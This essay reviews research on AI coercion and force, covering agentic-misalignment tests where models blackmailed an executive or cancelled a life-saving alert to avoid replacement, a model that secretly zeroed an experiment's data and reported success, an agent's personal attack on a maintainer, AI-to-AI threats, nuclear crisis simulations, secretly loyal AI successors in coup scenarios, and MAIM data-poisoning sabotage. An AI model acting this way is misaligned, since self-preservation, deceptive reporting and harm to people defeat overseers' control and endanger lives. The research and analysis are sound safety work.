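Tests of existing models give some evidence about whether AIs would use threats or force when these served their goals. In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published simulations with 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes them for a general audience. In the main scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible was having an affair. The model could accept replacement or use the affair to blackmail them.

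A second scenario put the executive in a server room with dangerously little oxygen and extreme heat. An automatic alert was about to summon the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. The researchers had told the model to promote American interests, and the executive planned to replace it with a model that had different goals. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces Anthropic's results, including these five models, which ran 100 times in each scenario:

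| Model | Blackmailed | Cancelled the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Some other models cancelled the alert much less often: Claude Sonnet 4 in 22 percent of runs, GPT-4.5 in 7 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The researchers also ran a control in which the model had no reason to want the executive dead, and excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1 percent of those runs. Careless use of the cancellation tool therefore cannot explain the high rates.

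Anthropic's tests offered one method of each of Schelling's kinds, though Anthropic does not use his terms. The blackmail was coercion, because revealing the affair would not save the model if the executive went ahead anyway. Cancelling the alert was closer to brute force, because it removed him without demanding anything. It would save the model only if nobody else carried out the replacement, which GPT-4.5 considered in one of the rare runs in which it let him die. The difference between the rates of blackmail and of cancelling the alert does not show which method a model preferred, because no model had to choose between them and the scenarios differed in other ways.

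The researchers deliberately left the models few options, and said so in their report. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived" and said that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They also warned that the prompts put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged the models to use them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

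These tests show that models can choose blackmail or killing without being told to. They don't show how often a model would do this if it had to discover the secret itself or could object to its replacement instead. They also reveal little about whether a model could take over. A model needs access to an executive's email to blackmail him, but to coerce a government it would need a threat that the government could not remove, and officials would need some reason to believe that giving in would help.

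### Later tests of the same behaviour

Low scores on newer versions of the tests are also hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Haiku 4.5 often said that the blackmail and murder scenarios were tests. In an explanation quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it withheld the full results because it did not trust that the model would behave the same way in a real emergency. In the original study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning.

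Training can reduce the behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its results on separate audits. A developer could therefore remove blackmail from a familiar scenario without making the model much safer elsewhere.

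In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in more recent models instead of repeating the blackmail test. In one scenario, a model working at an AI company objected to an experiment on another model, but its managers decided to continue. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would just restart it, so it secretly replaced the data with zeros and reported success. Because the team didn't know the model was resisting, it had no need to threaten them.

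Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for striking failures, and they caution against ranking models on 20 runs each. Gemini's output also included a statement that the situation might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs, but not in the run with the zeros.

They also describe a real attempt at coercion. A volunteer who maintained the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. By Schelling's reasoning, coercion requires harm that the victim can still prevent or reduce by complying, so the article could coerce him only if he expected further attacks or thought that accepting the code would repair some of the damage.

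### Threats from one AI to another

Manager Coercion Bench, which the research group Compassion in Machine Learning published in July 2026, tests whether models make threats when nobody's life or job is obviously at stake. A model needs a simple piece of office work from another AI, called Atlas, which politely refuses. The model can keep asking, report that the task has failed, or report that it is complete. The researchers rate the model's messages on a nine-step scale, from an ordinary request to a threat to Atlas's existence.

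In the basic version, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. In a later repetition of the test, two Claude models did so in only one of 60 conversations. When the researchers hid the scale from the four non-Anthropic models, calling them managers instead of equal colleagues raised the number of conversations with such threats from 109 to 166 out of 240.

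An explicit instruction not to coerce ended these threats in every model. That is encouraging for ordinary office work, but weaker evidence about an AI that is already disobeying people to take power. In the scenario, Atlas will also be decommissioned if it does not do the work, so some messages may have been warnings about what others would do rather than threats.

The test did not measure whether a model would carry out its threats. It also could not show whether the threats would work, because the researchers had set up Atlas to refuse every time.

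## People and states that use AI to seize, compel or deter

Even an AI that does exactly what its owner wants can change what people can take from one another by force and which threats they can make.

### Coups without willing soldiers

A dictator can't overpower a country by himself. He needs soldiers to shoot, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and he gets their help through pay, loyalty or fear. His brute force against opponents therefore depends on the choices of his own supporters, and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd limit what he can seize.

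Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove a leader's need for other people's cooperation, though it does not use Schelling's terms. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer have to win anyone over. Strikes might achieve little, since AI could do the strikers' work, and he could later replace even the people who had helped him take power. He could then use brute force to achieve aims that have always required the cooperation of thousands of people. Self-sufficient AI systems acting on their own behalf would be in much the same position.

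Forethought describes several ways people might use AI to seize power. A government might rush to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival. If the robots were built to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody had settled which comes first, they might carry out illegal orders. The head of an AI company could have its AI systems secretly build successors loyal to him, which would pass the army's security tests and act only once they were in service. Or a few people might keep for themselves an AI that could hack the army's existing robots.

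A partly automated coup would still involve coercion. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. Officers who stay in barracks because they expect to lose are responding to a threat. The more firepower the plotters' machines had, the less the plotters would depend on other officers deciding to stay out.

Forethought proposes safeguards that would restore something like the check that reluctant soldiers place on a coup. They include AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a rule that no one person may direct enough military systems to stage one. All this assumes AI and robots far more capable than today's. But the safeguards would have to be in place before the robots are deployed, since a leader who already commanded a loyal automated army could remove many of the safeguards.

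### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate other states or might lose control of it, and either would threaten their survival. A government that foresaw the sabotage might not attempt the project. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

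The sabotage could start quietly, with spies finding out what to target. Insiders or hackers might then corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, a state could openly use cyberweapons against the data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Sabotage is brute force, because a wrecked data centre stays wrecked whatever its owner decides. Threatening sabotage is deterrence. On most steps of this ladder it is deterrence by denial, because the threat is meant to convince the rival that its project would fail. Only the last step, attacks on unrelated assets, is mainly deterrence by punishment.

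Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that deterrence by denial is weak here, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, trying to build it costs 20, and halting is worth 0. If sabotage destroys only the project, the state will halt only if it thinks the sabotage has more than an 80 percent chance of succeeding. If superintelligence would be worth 1,000, that threshold rises to 98 percent. Adding punishment makes deterrence easier, since if successful sabotage would also do 80 worth of other damage, the threshold in the first case falls to about 44 percent.

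The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, doubts that sabotage could be anywhere near reliable enough. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers monitor training closely and can restore a version saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only causes delay, states would have to rely on punishment, which MIRI considers much more likely to escalate.

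In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat is useful even against a state that intends to race no matter what. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If rivals said they would attack the riskiest methods first, the state would also have a reason to choose safer ones. This is a fair reply, but it defends the weaker claim that the threat can slow a project down, rather than deter it.

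### Red lines, reach and credibility

A state that wants to avoid sabotage has to know which actions would provoke it, and its rivals have to be able to see whether the state has taken them. The main red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. Automation of research increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

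Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond, and that vague red lines can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no one has taken down its power grid. But the victim of such an attack would notice it immediately, while a secret research programme may leave other governments unsure whether anything has happened.

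Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. This would be compellence, since the rival would have to admit inspectors instead of just holding back. MIRI thinks the argument is circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to secure them. The state could threaten unrelated assets instead, but MIRI expects governments to resist that as blackmail. MIRI would prefer red lines at an earlier and more visible stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres, though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

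The threat also fails if the saboteur can't reach the target. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, just as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became well protected against hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead hope to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. The two approaches conflict, and security weak enough to keep a project within reach of rival governments can also let thieves in.

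Even a state that can reach the target may not dare to attack it. In *Coercive Cooperation*, the engineer Eric Drexler uses a distinction from Schelling's earlier book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A threat commits someone to a punishment he might rather not carry out when the time comes, while a warning tells the other side what he would have good reason to do anyway. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, and people believe it without further proof. A promise to launch nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally is a threat, which is harder to believe.

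MAIM can be either a warning or a threat. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to destroy it has a strong reason to hack the project, so announcing that it will do so is a warning. A missile strike on a nuclear power's territory could start the war that the attacker wants to avoid, so announcing one is closer to a threat, unless the attacker thinks that letting the project continue would be worse. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption rather than retaliation, which implies that it rests on warnings. A warning also gives the rival some assurance that it won't be attacked if it stops the project, because the reason for the attack would be gone.

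Drexler wants to use warnings for a more cooperative purpose. He argues that advanced AI could make defence so strong that the great powers would be safe from one another, and that a state which understood this could press a reluctant rival to accept such an arrangement. It could do so without making threats, by pointing out that an uncontrolled arms race might destroy them both. The proposal depends on whether AI can favour defence to that extent, which is hard to know in advance.

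In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These numbers are guesses, but they show how an argument can be plausible at each step and still probably fail.

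### Assurance between states

A state will halt only if it expects to be better off for doing so. In the example above, halting was worth 0, so sabotage had to succeed more than 80 percent of the time to make halting worthwhile. If the state thinks its rival will build superintelligence anyway and leave it with −100, that threshold rises to 90 percent. Delaney therefore thinks the United States would be more willing to slow down if China did too.

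The rival would also have to stop its sabotage, because a state gains little by staying behind the red line if sabotage is routine. MIRI reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects while both sides kept developing AI. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects or prepare attacks on them.

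If one state gets far ahead in AI, it may need to assure the others that it won't use its lead to destroy them, or they may attack while they still can. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might give that assurance. They consider the hardest case, an American advantage so great that it could threaten other countries' survival, though they aren't sure such an advantage is possible.

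The simplest measure is a public promise, since breaking it would damage the government's reputation. But an aggressive government could make the same promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. American voters might not punish their leaders for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries would have lost most of their means of punishing them. The same commitment problem could prevent a deal between humans and an AI whose power is growing. Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions may change, because one president's honest promise does not bind the next, and great power may corrupt even the president who made it.

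A more reliable method is to make the attack difficult or impossible. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. This resembles the safeguards against coups, with the AI refusing where a soldier might have. Other governments would have to verify that the systems had the rule and that nobody could remove it, and Delaney doubts that the United States would want to accept such a strict limit.

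Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the other side is uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give any country such an advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it to destroy the rival. The rival's overall risk of being destroyed this way is 12.5 percent. If it would start a preventive war at any risk above 10 percent, the United States need only bring the chance that it would use the advantage this way below 40 percent. If the rival were certain of the first two conditions, the United States would have to bring that chance below 10 percent. Modest measures might therefore work early on and fail later, when the lead had become obvious.

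### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Governments may also use AI for advice during a confrontation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) tested how GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash behave in one by having them play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

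The models escalated a great deal. The paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals or went further in 95 percent of games, and that 95 percent also reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use, although accounts differ on which of these the figure describes. The second figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it covers every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that only threaten a strategic attack. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, only because the simulation randomly replaced some chosen actions with more extreme ones.

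Nuclear threats seldom changed the opponent's behaviour. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signals to strikes. For actions at the level of nuclear use, Payne gives a rate of 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another. Opponents de-escalated at a similar rate after explicit threats such as "if you do this, I will do that" (77 of 285, or 27 percent).

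Even these successes were limited, because the models de-escalated only by fighting less hard. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of the actions chosen.

Payne concludes that the models used nuclear weapons for compellence rather than deterrence, because escalation won territory without making opponents back down. By Schelling's definition, winning territory this way is closer to brute force, since compellence works only if the opponent complies.

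### What the game rewarded

The rules partly explain these results. On each turn, territory moved towards the side that had chosen the more extreme action, and a large enough gain won the game. Once either side had used a nuclear weapon, even a threat against cities won territory at its full value, whatever the opponent did. In the game between two copies of Claude, one was close to defeat when it threatened a strategic attack while the other made a lesser nuclear threat. The difference won the first copy the game, although the other had not given in to anything.

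Conceding had no comparable reward. It meant losing territory with no promise that the opponent would stop, and surrendering meant losing the game. Players also read in the scenarios that they would lose their allies or their regime if they backed down, while the rules did not penalize civilian deaths. Schelling's conditions for coercion were therefore mostly missing, because war destroyed little that mattered in the game and the victim avoided little harm by complying. The models did not see the numbers behind the actions, but they could see how territory changed after each turn.

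The rules can't explain why the models behaved so differently. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. It lost every open-ended game against the other models, usually by holding back while they escalated. It won 75 percent of its games with a deadline, and it reached the level of nuclear use in all of them, compared with 17 percent of its open-ended games. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Still, an official who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it would act with one.

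The models were also poor at assurance. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels it went further than it had said in 60 to 70 percent of cases, so an opponent could not rely on its stated limits. Accidental escalations occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told the other side that they were unintended. An adviser with the same habits might help a government make more frightening threats but neglect to explain how the other side could avoid them.

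That is a reason for caution about AI advisers, but it doesn't show how they would perform. The models made the decisions themselves rather than advising, they played only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three. A better test of coercion would count the damage from war and let a side that conceded keep something of value.
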